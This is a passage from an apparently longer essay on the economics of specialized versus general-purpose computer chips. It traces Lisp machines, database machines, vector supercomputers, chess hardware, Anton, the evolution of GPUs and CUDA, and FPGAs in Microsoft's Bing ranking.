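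Neither calculation includes the hardware's value after the job ends. A company can move its CPUs or GPUs to another job or sell them, but a chip that does only the old job may be worth almost nothing. Adding resale value would raise the lifetime that a specialized chip needs to repay its design cost.

Competition between suppliers can strengthen or weaken the case for a custom chip. Thompson and Spanuth assume that all chips carry the same profit margin, but a buyer of AI chips may be paying a dominant supplier far more than the chips cost to make. HotHardware describes OpenAI as paying a premium on every ChatGPT query because it relies on Nvidia, the main GPU maker. A company in that position could save money with a custom chip even if it were no faster than the one it replaced. But the supplier can respond by cutting its prices, which reduces C and therefore the savings meant to repay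 the design cost.

The largest omission is that the rate of improvement, g, depends on what buyers choose. Sales of general chips pay for the next generation, which attracts more buyers. Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in the decade to 2017, which no single user of its processors could have financed. When large users leave for custom chips, less money is available to improve the general ones, so g falls and custom chips become attractive to more users. Cloud companies can soften the effect on small customers by designing specialized chips and renting them out. Climate modellers and other researchers with unusual calculations may be too few for that, which would leave them with general chips that improve more slowly.

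## How microprocessors displaced specialized computers

A microprocessor is a CPU on a single chip. In the late 1970s microprocessors were cheap and slow, and people who needed more speed could buy a computer designed for their kind of work. By the early 2000s most of those computers had disappeared, and chips developed for desktop machines and servers did the work instead. General chips improved by about 50 percent a year for much of this period, enough to close a tenfold lead in under six years. The specialized machines disappeared for other reasons too, and at least one later family of them has kept a large lead over general chips.

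### Lisp machines

Early AI researchers favoured the programming language Lisp. A Lisp program doesn't declare in advance whether an item is a number, a piece of text or a list, so the computer has to check while the program runs. The computer also has to recycle memory that the program no longer needs, which is called garbage collection. Ordinary computers did both in software, which was slow. The PDP-10, a common machine in AI laboratories, also packed the two addresses in each link of a list into one 36-bit word, so an address had 18 bits and could point to only about 262,000 places in memory.

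Researchers at MIT designed a computer without these problems, and in 1980 many of them helped to found a company, Symbolics, to sell it. Four bits of every 32-bit word recorded what kind of item the word held, and the hardware checked these bits as programs ran. Special instructions helped with garbage collection. *Symbolics, Inc*, a student case study at MIT by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports a claim by the company's chief executive that one basic operation, passing a message between parts of a program, took 3.5 microseconds, compared with 1,000 on a conventional computer. The machine had no significant advantage on programs in other languages, and the chief executive conceded that a well-written database ran faster on a VAX, a general-purpose minicomputer.

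In 1988 a Symbolics computer cost between $36,000 and $125,000. A Sun Microsystems workstation with a general-purpose processor started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for developing programs, and could do many other jobs. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, and the company filed for bankruptcy a few years later.

Lisp machines may still have been the better design for running Lisp. Withington (1991), who worked at the Lisp machine maker Symbolics, wrote in *The Lisp Machine* that firms selling Lisp for ordinary microprocessors admitted, "perhaps begrudgingly", that Lisp machines still matched or beat them. He had an obvious interest in saying so. He is more convincing when he goes against that interest and describes the machines' weakness, which was that the market was so small that they always used chip technology a few generations old.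 Meanwhile, compilers, the programs that translate a language into machine instructions, had improved enough to do much of what the special hardware did.

Graylin and colleagues mostly blame Symbolics' management. The company delivered its main products one and two years late, built its own monitors, and for years refused to sell its admired software without its expensive computer. Much of the demand had also come from researchers funded by the US missile defence programme, and it shrank as that funding shrank. By 1988 there were some 7,000 Lisp machines, possibly more than the number of experienced Lisp programmers. But Symbolics' mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because competition from Sun eventually drove every other maker of Lisp machines out of the market too.

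### Database machines

Database machines moved the search for records closer to the disk. In the 1970s several research groups designed disks with a processor for every track or every read head, so that the disk would send only matching records to the main computer.

Boral and DeWitt (1983) argued in *Database machines* that disks couldn't supply data fast enough to keep a database machine's many processors busy. If a disk delivers 2 million characters a second and each processor can check 1 million, two processors can keep up with the disk, and a machine with a hundred leaves 98 idle. Faster microprocessors make this worse, since one may soon be enough. Boral and DeWitt suggested spreading data across many ordinary disks that read in step, or keeping the most useful data in a very large memory. Either approach would supply data faster without special search processors.

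The designers had also concentrated on brute-force parallel search, which software could avoid. Boral and Redfield classified about twenty designs in *Database Machine Morphology* and found that most research went into this kind of search and little into how to store the data. An index, like the index of a book, lets an ordinary computer find a record by reading a few blocks of the disk, so hardware that read the whole disk quickly had to compete with programs that read only those blocks.

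Database designers kept the parallelism but moved it into software. DeWitt and Gray later described the field's shift from "exotic hardware" to conventional computers, each with its own processor, memory and disks. Each computer searches its own slice of the data, and the system combines the answers. Teradata made this change early. *Database machines and data warehouse appliances* (2008) counts the company, with Britton-Lee, as one of the first two significant makers of database machines. But Teradata's processors came from Intel, and its main custom hardware was the network that joined them.

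### Vector supercomputers and the killer micros

A vector processor applies one instruction to a list of numbers. On the Cray-1, which Seymour Cray's company first delivered in 1976, a single instruction could add 64 pairs of numbers. This saves most of the work of handling instructions, and it suits weather models and other simulations that repeat the same arithmetic across a grid. The Cray-1 was more than ten times as fast as conventional computers, according to *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999). It was also the fastest machine of its time on scalar code, which handles one number at a time. Cray sold 65 of them.

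During the 1980s, speed alone stopped being enough to sell a supercomputer. Car makers and oil companies bought Cray's later machines partly because the machines ran a standard operating system and the engineering software these companies already used. A competitor, ETA Systems, built a machine with a much higher peak speed than Cray's but neglected the software, and its parent company closed ETA in April 1989.

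In October 1989 Eugene Brooks, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, predicted the end of custom supercomputer processors. In the online discussion *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (McCalpin, 1989), he claimed that the best microprocessors already beat supercomputers on scalar code and would overtake them on vector code within a few years. He expected supercomputers would then consist of hundreds or thousands of mass-produced microprocessors, with custom hardware mainly in the network between them. Another participant, Eric Raymond, argued that makers of mass-market chips could spread development costs over so many buyers that they could afford to push the technology further than anyone else. He said mass-market chips had already overtaken the Lisp machine for this reason.

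John McCalpin objected that some of his programs, which needed a great deal of data from memory, ran over 100 times faster on an ETA supercomputer than on a workstation with a good microprocessor. A processor that multiplies two numbers and stores the result every clock cycle has to move 24 bytes per cycle, and he doubted that makers of ordinary chips would pay for memory connections that most of their customers didn't need. But he also said that users might leave supercomputers before microprocessors caught up, because supercomputers are shared. A workstation with a small vector unit ran his programs at a twentieth of the ETA's speed, so anyone who got less than 1.2 hours a day on the ETA would finish sooner with a workstation running all day.

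The Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the most powerful computers, started in 1993. According to *Architectural Changes*, vector machines made up 60 to 70 percent of the list that year and 40 percent by the end of 1994. In November 1998, machines built from microprocessors held all top ten places for the first time. Several came from Cray, which had begun to build supercomputers around another firm's microprocessor.

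Supercomputer builders then dropped most of the remaining custom parts and turned to clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers joined by a network, often one that anyone can buy. Clusters offered roughly ten times as much computing per dollar. In *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing*, Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (2005) counted 7 clusters on the list in November 1999 and 294 five years later. Systems with Intel processors rose from 6 to 318 between 2000 and 2004, after Intel had improved the memory speed and high-precision arithmetic of its desktop chips. Microprocessors displaced specialized computers partly because of these improvements, which made them better suited to scientific work.

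McCalpin's objection still applied. According to TOP500, a Japanese vector machine, the Earth Simulator, took first place in 2002 and held it for five consecutive lists. It ran many scientific programs with unusual efficiency, but it cost the Japanese government about $500 million, including its building. Vector processing still worked well for some jobs, but it had lost the customers who needed cheap computers.

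### Deep Blue, Hydra and the chess programs

In chess, better methods mattered more than faster general-purpose chips. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, was a 30-node supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. The general-purpose processors explored the first moves of each line of play in software, and the chess chips explored the last few and scored the resulting positions. Together they could examine about 200 million positions a second, while a good program on a PC examined perhaps a few hundred thousand. The designers could adjust how much weight the chips gave to each feature of a position, but some improvements required a new chip, and the team designed one for the rematch after losing to Kasparov in 1996.

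By 2006 an ordinary PC with two Intel processors could run the program Deep Fritz at about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Deep Fritz still beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two.

Much of the difference came from searching fewer bad moves. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. A standard method, alpha-beta pruning, skips replies that can't affect the decision, which at best leaves about 6 choices to examine per turn. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, enough to search 13 or 14 turns ahead at 6 choices per turn. Later programs pruned more aggressively. One method lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the program's position is still very good, the program spends little more time on that line, on the assumption that a real move would be good too. If such methods reduce the choices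 to 3 per turn, a PC that examines 8 million positions a second can search 19 turns ahead in the same three minutes. These are round numbers for illustration, and a program that prunes this heavily will sometimes miss a good move, so the extra depth improves its play less than the difference in turns suggests.

An even more extreme case is Pocket Fritz 4, a program that won a 2009 tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Its opponents were weaker than Kasparov, but better phone chips cannot explain the result without much better software.

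The chess computer Hydra ran the end of its search and its scoring of positions on FPGAs, chips that its developers, led by Chrilly Donninger and Ulf Lorenz, could rewire between events. In June 2005 it beat Michael Adams, one of the world's strongest players, by 5.5 points to 0.5. Six months later Vasik Rajlich released Rybka, an ordinary PC program that was soon well ahead of its commercial rivals. No public match settled whether Rybka was stronger than Hydra, but the PC programs kept improving and Hydra's developers stopped competing, probably in part because a new idea takes much longer to build and debug as a circuit than as a program. A programmer could try an idea in the morning, test it in hundreds of fast games overnight, and drop it the next day if it didn't help.

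### Anton, the machine that stayed ahead

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, builds computers called Anton that simulate how proteins and other molecules move. The method, molecular dynamics, calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating a millisecond takes about 400 billion steps.

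The first Anton began operating in 2008 and made simulations of around a millisecond possible, roughly a hundred times longer than the longest before it. In 2014 the laboratory reported that Anton 2 simulated a standard test system of 23,558 atoms at 85 microseconds a day, 180 times faster than any general-purpose supercomputer or commodity hardware, including GPUs. In 2021 it reported that Anton 3 was about ten times faster than Anton 2 and over 100 times faster than any other supercomputer then available. These are the builder's own measurements, but the lead is so large that a less favourable comparison would be unlikely to remove it.

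Anton is faster than a cluster largely because each step of a simulation needs the result of the last, so adding processors helps only if it shortens every step. Anton 2 took about 2.5 microseconds per step. In an ordinary cluster, sending a message between computers can take a microsecond or more, and each step needs several rounds of messages. A cluster therefore stops getting faster long before it reaches Anton's speed, however many processors it has. Anton's designers built the network into the same chips that do the arithmetic, and on the first machine a message between neighbouring chips took about 160 nanoseconds.

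The physics made it practical to build the most computationally demanding part of the calculation into fixed circuits. Most of the arithmetic calculates the forces between pairs of atoms, which depend on the distance between the atoms and on properties such as their electric charge. Researchers have refined the numbers in these formulas for decades while keeping much the same form, so a circuit that reads the numbers from a table can remain useful through many revisions. Parts of the calculation that change more often, such as methods for controlling temperature, run on programmable cores on the same chip.

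Anton's speed advantage applies to single long simulations. A scientist who needs thousands of short, independent simulations can run them side by side on GPUs, and then the cost per simulation matters more than the speed of each. The speed figures also don't show that Anton repaid its design cost, because the laboratory builds the machines mainly for its own research and doesn't depend on selling them. The calculations themselves may also start to change more often, because some researchers now use neural networks to calculate the forces more accurately, and those networks change from year to year.

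### Which defeats the cost model explains

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* attributes the success of general chips to more than their generality. Its cost model weighs a custom chip's speed and design cost against the steady improvement of general chips, and it explains some defeats of specialized computers better than others.

Lisp machines fit Thompson and Spanuth's model well. In the model, a specialized chip that doubles speed needs a million sales to be worthwhile. Even if designing a chip in the 1980s cost a tenth of what they assume, it would have needed about 100,000 sales, and only about 7,000 Lisp machines existed. Better management might have saved Symbolics as a software company, but it probably could not have saved the hardware.

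Vector supercomputers partly fit the model. The world had 530 of them in 1992, but each sold for so much that the model's volumes for $50 chips don't apply. The model's other variable, the improvement of general chips, does explain why a tenfold lead was not enough. The vendors' troubles are weaker evidence, because companies that had chosen microprocessors failed too. Thinking Machines used Sun's processors in the computer that led the first Top500 list, and stopped making hardware a year later. Of the 14 major supercomputer companies of the early 1990s, only four survived the decade on their own, and three of those were Japanese makers of vector machines.

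Database machines failed because their processors had to wait for the disk, so custom hardware gave almost no speedup to justify its design cost. Deep Blue was a one-off demonstration that IBM retired after the match, so sales volume didn't matter. Its chips became outdated quickly because the best way to play chess on a computer kept changing, even though the rules of chess did not. A custom chip needs the computation to stay the same, which a fixed goal doesn't guarantee.

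Vector machines fit poorly with the rule that specialized chips win where the job stays the same. Weather models needed the same kind of grid arithmetic throughout the 1990s, yet vector processors lost most of the market. A stable job gives a specialized chip time to earn back its cost, but a general-purpose chip that improves by half every year can overtake it before that happens.

Anton is harder to interpret because it arrived after improvement in general-purpose chips had slowed, so its success could owe as much to its timing as to the stability of the physics it simulates. An earlier series of computers, called GRAPE, helps separate these explanations. Astronomers at the University of Tokyo built them from 1989, with custom chips that calculated the gravitational pull between pairs of stars. GRAPE-4 reached a peak of about a trillion operations a second in 1995, two years before any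 general-purpose supercomputer passed that speed on the Top500's standard test. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a custom chip could stay ahead even while microprocessors were improving fastest, provided that its formula was fixed and the gain from specialization was large.

The dominance of microprocessors in supercomputing was also temporary. In 2018, for the first time, the new machines on the Top500 list got more of their combined performance from specialized processors than from CPUs, and GPUs supplied much of it.

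## How graphics chips became general-purpose processors

The GPUs that supply much of the computing power in recent supercomputers descend from circuits that could only draw triangles. In the late 1990s, games could not reprogram the graphics chip in a PC. Ten years later, chips from the same line were running chemistry simulations.

### The fixed pipeline

A 3D game stores each object as a mesh of triangles. Graphics hardware turns the mesh into a picture through a fixed sequence of stages called the graphics pipeline.

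The first stage takes the vertices, or corners, of the triangles and multiplies each one's position by a 4-by-4 table of numbers that describes the camera's position and angle. It then divides by distance so that faraway things look smaller, and calculates how much light falls on each corner. The next stage joins the corners into triangles, cuts off whatever falls outside the screen, and works out which pixels each triangle covers. The pixel stage gives each of those pixels a colour, mostly by looking it up in a texture, which is a picture of a surface such as brick or skin, stretched over the triangle. The last stage compares the pixel's distance from the camera with the nearest distance recorded so far at that spot, and discards the pixel if it is farther away.

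Nvidia's RIVA 128 chip (1997) had circuits for processing pixels and left the vertices to the PC's CPU. The GeForce 256 (1999) also handled vertices and lighting, and Nvidia called it the first GPU. Lindholm (2026), in *Programmable Graphics Pipelines*, recalls designing its vertex unit with one colleague in six months, too little time to build a programmable processor. He wrote one list of about 150 operations that covered every case, and about 60 on-off settings determined which of them the hardware carried out. A game could switch on another light, but adding an operation required a new chip. The unit took up about 6 percent of the chip and was faster than the vertex hardware of a 1996 Silicon Graphics workstation, at a thousandth of the cost.

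Even the look of surfaces was built into the hardware. According to *How GPUs Work* (Luebke and Humphreys, 2007), the traditional pipeline used a lighting formula that approximates plastic, with a dull base colour and a shiny highlight.

### Why games needed programs

Wood, glass, skin and fur reflect light differently, and an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, argues that the only reasonable way to handle them is to write a separate program for each material. The article contrasts this with video decoding, where a fixed circuit could be enough. Video files follow published standards, so every decoder has to do the same calculation.

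Games are under the opposite pressure. Looking different helps to sell them, so competing developers kept changing what they needed graphics chips to do. Lindholm says developers worried that their games wouldn't stand out if everyone used the same fixed features. Nvidia was already trying to have a new product ready every spring and autumn, but designing chips faster wouldn't have solved the problem, because many games needed different effects at the same time and one chip had to run them all.

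Researchers at Silicon Graphics found a way to produce new effects on fixed hardware by breaking a complicated effect into simple steps and sending the whole scene through the pipeline once for each step. This made the pipeline behave like a programmable computer, but a slow one, because every instruction required drawing the scene again.

### Programmable shaders

Silicon Graphics had used programmable processors for vertices since the late 1980s, but wrote the programs itself. It once let an important customer write its own programs, and the result was a disaster because nobody maintained or tested the code. The company also changed to a different processor in almost every generation, so old programs wouldn't have run on new machines. Nvidia's chief technology officer, Curtis Priem, also worried about compatibility, so he banned downloadable code from the GeForce 256.

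Nvidia lifted the ban with the GeForce 3 in 2001. Game developers could write a vertex shader, a short program that the chip runs for every vertex. One of Lindholm's examples has 21 instructions. It blends a point's positions in two poses of an object to get a position in between, then does the usual camera and lighting calculations. Programs for pixels were rudimentary on the GeForce 3, and their most popular use was reflections in water. They became much more capable in 2002 and 2003.

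Microsoft's DirectX 8 dealt with the compatibility problem by defining one form of vertex program that every chip maker had to support. SIGGRAPH's *The Eras of GPU Development* (2025) also identifies each later step with new programming interfaces, mostly from Microsoft.

The flexibility took up chip area, though it is hard to say how much. Lindholm limited the extra area by turning his fixed list of operations into the new unit's instruction set. Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008) say in *NVIDIA Tesla* that making the vertex and pixel processors more general increased their area and development cost, but give no figures. Programmability also removed a testing burden, because each new effect had added settings to the fixed unit and engineers had to test more and more combinations of them.

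### One processor for vertices and pixels

By 2005 Nvidia's GeForce 7 had 8 processors for vertices and 24 for pixels. No fixed ratio suits every scene. A wall close to the camera may be two large triangles that cover most of the screen, so the vertex processors are almost idle. A distant crowd may be thousands of tiny triangles, so the pixel processors have to wait for the vertex processors.

Suppose each processor does one unit of work per tick. If a frame needs 16 units of vertex work and 240 of pixel work, the 24 pixel processors take 10 ticks, whereas 32 processors that could do either kind of work would take 8. If a frame needs 160 units of vertex work and 96 of pixel work, the 8 vertex processors take 20 ticks, and the shared processors still take 8. Even if each shared processor were a quarter larger, so that fewer fit on the chip, the shared design would match the separate one on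 the first frame and take half as long on the second.

Nvidia made this change in November 2006 with the GeForce 8800, which had 128 identical processors. Microsoft's Xbox 360 had used an early version of the idea a year before. One team could now design one processor, instead of two teams designing two. Scheduling became more complicated, and *NVIDIA Tesla* describes balancing the different kinds of work as one of the harder design problems. General hardware was useful here within a single application because the proportions of the work kept changing from one scene to the next.

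The designers left some stages fixed, including the one that finds which pixels a triangle covers and the one that filters textures. *Evolution of Graphics Pipelines*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that such stages do well-defined tasks far more efficiently than a programmable processor could, and that they would gain much less from being programmable.

### Scientific work disguised as graphics

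Scientists had noticed shaders before 2006. According to Dally, Keckler and Kirk's *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (2021), a GeForce 6 could do up to 108 billion calculations a second, while a CPU of the time could do 8 billion. But a GPU accepted only drawing commands, so scientists had to present their calculations as pictures.

To simulate heat spreading through a metal plate, for example, a programmer could store the temperatures as colours in a texture and tell the GPU to draw a rectangle with one pixel for each temperature. For each pixel, the shader read the texture at that point and its four neighbours, and output the new temperature as a colour. The finished picture became the texture for the next step. This worked for grids, but a shader could write only to its own pixel, so calculations that needed to write elsewhere were awkward or slow.

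In Brook, a programming language from Stanford, the programmer described a stream of data and a small function to apply to every item in it, and software translated the description into drawing commands for the graphics chip. Ian Buck, Brook's main developer, joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped develop CUDA, which Nvidia introduced with the GeForce 8800 and released to programmers in 2007.

CUDA extends the programming language C. The programmer writes a function for one thread, meaning one sequence of instructions, and the GPU runs thousands of copies. To add two lists of a thousand numbers, the program uses a thousand threads that each add one pair, so it needs no loop. The chip had new hardware that let threads read and write anywhere in memory, exchange results through a small shared memory, and wait for each other. Graphics shaders don't communicate with each other, so people who bought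 the card for games paid for some circuits that mainly helped scientists.

Nickolls and Dally (2010) attribute the growth of GPUs to demand for faster and more detailed graphics, with transistor counts doubling roughly every 18 months. CUDA let scientists use chips whose development gamers had largely paid for.

Programmers were soon using CUDA for chemistry, sorting, searching and physics. Most existing scientific software did one thing at a time, so Nvidia's chief scientist, David Kirk, and Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois started a course to teach parallel programming. In 2010 Nvidia added better support for high-precision arithmetic and error checking in memory, which scientists needed and games mostly didn't.

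### What a GPU still does badly

A CPU is designed to finish one sequence of instructions, or thread, quickly, while a GPU is designed to finish a large amount of work in total, even if each thread is slow. The GeForce 8800 could keep 12,288 threads in progress, in groups of 32 called warps. All the threads in a warp normally carry out the same instruction at the same time, so the chip fetches and decodes it once for all 32. In the simple CPU described earlier, handling instructions took about 200 picojoules for every 10 used for arithmetic. If a GPU used the same energy to handle each instruction, sharing it among 32 threads would reduce it to about 6 picojoules per thread.

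A GPU also runs other warps while one waits for data from off-chip memory, which can take hundreds of clock cycles to arrive. This keeps the chip busy only if the program has enough threads.

GPUs slow down when threads in the same warp take different branches. Suppose a shader needs 50 instructions for water and a different 50 for sand. A warp that covers only water runs 50 instructions. A warp on the shoreline runs all 100, with the sand threads idle during the first half and the water threads idle during the second. If all 32 threads need different instructions, the warp runs at a thirty-second of its full speed. The GPU is still general in the sense that it can do the calculation correctly, but it no longer does it efficiently.

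Choosing the warp size means choosing how general the chip should be. Smaller warps handle branches better but have more instruction overhead. Lindholm recalls that a colleague told him warps of at least 12 threads would be efficient. He rounded this up to 16, and the finished design used 32, still much smaller than the groups in earlier GPUs.

### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network, later known as AlexNet, to recognize what was in photographs, using two GeForce 580s, consumer graphics cards made for games. Dally and colleagues say that training took two weeks, but the AlexNet team reported five to six days. The network won that year's ImageNet competition by such a wide margin that most computer vision researchers stopped designing their own rules for detecting edges and shapes and switched to neural networks.

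Nvidia hadn't designed the GeForce 580 for neural networks. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Most of those calculations don't depend on each other, and neither do most of the calculations for drawing pixels. Bitcoin miners had already found another unplanned use for GPUs. A GeForce 256 could have done neither job, even with more transistors, because it couldn't run a customer's program.

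Dally and colleagues argue that fast hardware was the missing ingredient, since the core methods dated from the 1980s or earlier. Two of the three work for Nvidia and the third used to, so they have reason to emphasize the role of hardware. But they also report that researchers at Google used 16,000 CPUs to train a network to find cats in internet images, and that a later team repeated the experiment with 48 GPUs. A difference that large probably determined which experiments a university group could afford.

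GPUs fit deep learning well partly because they were flexible, but *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* points out that deep learning users also redesigned their algorithms to suit GPUs. Methods that needed a lot of branching had no comparable hardware available, so AlexNet is better evidence that GPUs are flexible within a broad family of calculations than that they are equally good at everything.

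### The wheel of reincarnation

In 1968 the computer scientists T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described a similar change in much older display hardware. On some early computers the CPU drew every point on the screen, and the screen went dark whenever the CPU did something else. Designers therefore added a circuit that could read a list of points from memory and keep drawing them. They then let the circuit jump to another list, so that it could reuse the points for a letter such as A. They also gave it arithmetic for drawing lines and the ability to make decisions for drawing other shapes. Eventually the display circuit was a computer in its own right, and its designers felt they needed to add a simpler circuit to take over the drawing.

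Myer and Sutherland called this the wheel of reincarnation. Each turn of the wheel returns to the original simple design but adds one more general-purpose computer. According to TUHS's *Origins of the frame buffer device* (2023), a mailing-list discussion of Unix history, they concluded that computing power serving the whole system was preferable to power dedicated to the display.

Graphics chips have gone from specialized to programmable and back at least once. Silicon Graphics began in the early 1980s with a chip specialized for vertex calculations, then replaced it with more programmable processors, which accumulated many kinds of extra code. Nvidia returned vertex calculations to a fixed circuit in 1999 and made that circuit programmable in 2001. GPUs have remained different from CPUs. They can be programmed for a range of work that CPUs do slowly, so a computer has a reason to keep both.

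### Specialized units return

Since 2017 Nvidia has added fixed circuits to its programmable GPUs. The Volta GPU of that year introduced tensor cores, which multiply two 4-by-4 tables of numbers and add the result to a third. One instruction performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, whereas the most complex instruction on Nvidia's 2012 GPUs performed one of each. This matrix arithmetic had become common and stable enough to justify its own circuit, while a neural network's overall design could stay in software.

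According to Dally and colleagues, Nvidia's GPUs became 317 times as fast at running trained networks between 2012 and 2020. High-precision scientific arithmetic improved by about 35 percent a year, or 11-fold over the same eight years. The larger figure is not a like-for-like comparison, because the newer chips use 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones and get part of their speed by skipping zeros. Dally and colleagues expect progress on neural networks to slow to about 35 percent a year as well, once the designs mature and further gains come only from better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call this levelling-off the accelerator wall.

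The Turing generation, from 2018, added units for ray tracing, which creates realistic shadows and reflections by following the paths of light rays through a scene. The chip has to find which triangle each ray hits first. Software groups the triangles in boxes inside larger boxes, so a ray that misses a box can skip everything in it. Neighbouring rays soon need different boxes, so the search runs inefficiently on warps. But the geometric calculations are the same for every game, so Nvidia could build the search into a circuit and leave a shader to compute the surface's colour. With the next generation's faster units, frames took a third to half as long to render as with ray tracing done entirely in software on a GPU.

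Game developers have since found a use for the tensor cores too. A neural network running on them helps produce the final image, which speeds up ray tracing.

Lindholm has proposed a graphics pipeline in which either a fixed circuit or a shader can fill any stage, to make it easier to move work between circuits and software. Designers would remove a circuit if a shader did the job better, and turn an important shader into a circuit if it was too slow. He thinks this change is unlikely without outside pressure, because designers would have to alter many parts of the chip at once. If it does not happen, he expects graphics to move to CUDA eventually.

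## Reconfigurable chips between software and fixed circuits

A GPU's designers decide which operations get their own circuits, and the buyer can then change only the software. An FPGA lets the buyer change the circuits too.

### A circuit made of memory

An FPGA's basic block is a lookup table, a tiny memory that stores the output of a logic function for every possible input. For example, binary addition goes column by column, as on paper, and each column adds one digit from each number plus any carry from the column before. The column passes on a carry if at least two of those three bits are 1. An ASIC would compute the carry with a few logic gates, while an FPGA stores the answer for all eight combinations of the three bits.

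| First digit | Second digit | Carry in | Stored answer (carry out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three input bits are the address of a slot, and the block outputs the bit stored there. If an engineer replaces the last column with 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the same block produces the sum digit instead of the carry. Eight stored bits have 256 possible settings, so the block can perform any of 256 functions.

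Lookup tables on real chips are larger. *Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019) describes a family of chips whose tables take six inputs. Modern FPGAs can have millions of tables. Each table has one or two flip-flops next to it, each of which holds a bit until the next clock tick. Programmable switches connect the blocks, so an engineer can send the carry from one column to the next. A file called a bitstream sets the contents of every table and the position of every switch.

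Some functions, such as multiplication, need too many tables. Multiplying an 18-bit number by a 27-bit number produces 486 one-bit products, which the circuit must add up. Early FPGAs had only tables and wiring, and according to *A High-Fidelity Flow Solver for Unstructured Meshes on Field-Programmable Gate Arrays* (2021), multiplications often filled the whole chip. Manufacturers therefore added fixed multipliers and blocks of memory, which *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) compares to small ASICs embedded in the FPGA. So modern FPGAs are partly specialized, and engineers use the reconfigurable part to connect the fixed blocks and to perform functions those blocks can't.

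### What the flexibility costs

Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, used standard design software to lay out a varied set of circuit designs both on an Altera FPGA and as ASICs, with 90-nanometre transistors in each case. They rejected any design whose two versions differed by more than 5 percent in the number of flip-flops, since the software might have built two different circuits. The table shows how much worse the FPGA was on average.

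| Parts of the FPGA used | Area | Delay | Power used in switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35× | 3.4× | 14× |
| With fixed multipliers | 25× | 3.5× | 12× |
| With fixed memory blocks | 33× | 3.5× | 14× |
| With both | 18× | 3.0× | 7.1× |

Most of an FPGA's extra area goes to the wiring. In a similar FPGA that Kuon and Rose modelled, the tables and flip-flops took up only 3.4 percent of a block and its surrounding connections. An ASIC needs roughly that 3.4 percent and few of the switches in the wiring, so this difference alone would make the FPGA about 29 times as large.

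Because area and delay compound, a circuit that is 35 times as large and 3.4 times as slow does about 1/120 as much work per unit of silicon. With both kinds of fixed block, the figure is about 1/54. An FPGA could still use much less energy than a CPU, since the general-purpose processors in the video-encoding experiment started out using 500 times as much energy as an ASIC.

Fixed blocks help only if they suit the design. One design needed to multiply 5-bit numbers, and using the FPGA's smallest fixed multiplier, built for 9 bits, made the design larger. The blocks also did little to increase speed, partly because signals had to travel to wherever the multipliers were on the chip. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every fixed block on the chip could narrow the area gap to a factor of about 4.7, but none of their designs came close.

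They counted only the parts of the FPGA that each design used, which favours the FPGA because the buyer pays for the whole chip. But comparing chips by area favours the ASIC. The cost of a small chip depends a lot on its package and external connections, so 35 times the area doesn't mean 35 times the price.

*Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025) supports their explanation. It compared the same simple processor on a 20-nanometre FPGA and a 7-nanometre ASIC. Wiring accounted for most of the delay on the FPGA, and logic for most of it on the ASIC. The comparison doesn't update their numbers, because the FPGA uses an older generation of transistors and the difference in speed reflects both its age and its flexibility.

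### Bing's search ranking

Microsoft tested whether FPGAs were worth using in its own data centres despite this drawback. *A Reconfigurable Fabric for Accelerating Large-Scale Datacenter Services* (Putnam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2016) explains that general-purpose processors were no longer improving fast enough, but that data-centre services change so quickly that the fixed circuits of ASICs would soon be obsolete. Microsoft also wanted all its servers to be alike, because identical machines are easier to manage.

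In the project, called Catapult, the team put one FPGA in each of 1,632 servers. Of these, 672 ranked results for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and the rest supplied them with queries and documents. To rank a page, the software first calculates thousands of features, such as how often each search word appears in it. On the FPGA, 43 separate circuits read the same document at once and calculate nearly 4,500 features. A GPU would be slow at so many different operations on one document. It could process many searches together, but then each user would have to wait for the group. GPUs also needed more power than the 25 watts available in the server slot.

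The whole calculation needed seven FPGAs in a row, with an eighth as a spare, so the team connected the FPGAs in each rack of 48 servers with a separate network. With the FPGAs, each ranking server handled 95 percent more queries while still answering 95 percent of them within Bing's time limit. At the same load, the time within which 95 percent of queries were answered fell by 29 percent.

The FPGAs raised power consumption by 10 percent and the total cost of owning a server by less than 30 percent. Since the servers did almost twice the work for less than 1.3 times the cost, they delivered at least 50 percent more ranking per dollar. Microsoft's own engineers reported this result and didn't publish the underlying costs, but they measured it on a commercial service at a realistic scale. Researchers have reported larger gains, of 10 to 100 times, for single functions. Microsoft moved only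 part of the ranking software to the FPGAs, so Amdahl's law probably explains some of the difference.

### How quickly an FPGA can change

Loading a finished design into an FPGA takes seconds. Producing the bitstream, the file that gets loaded, can take hours because the software has to place every piece of the circuit on the chip and then route all the connections. Creating the design typically takes weeks or months, while a new ASIC takes two to three years from concept to the factory.

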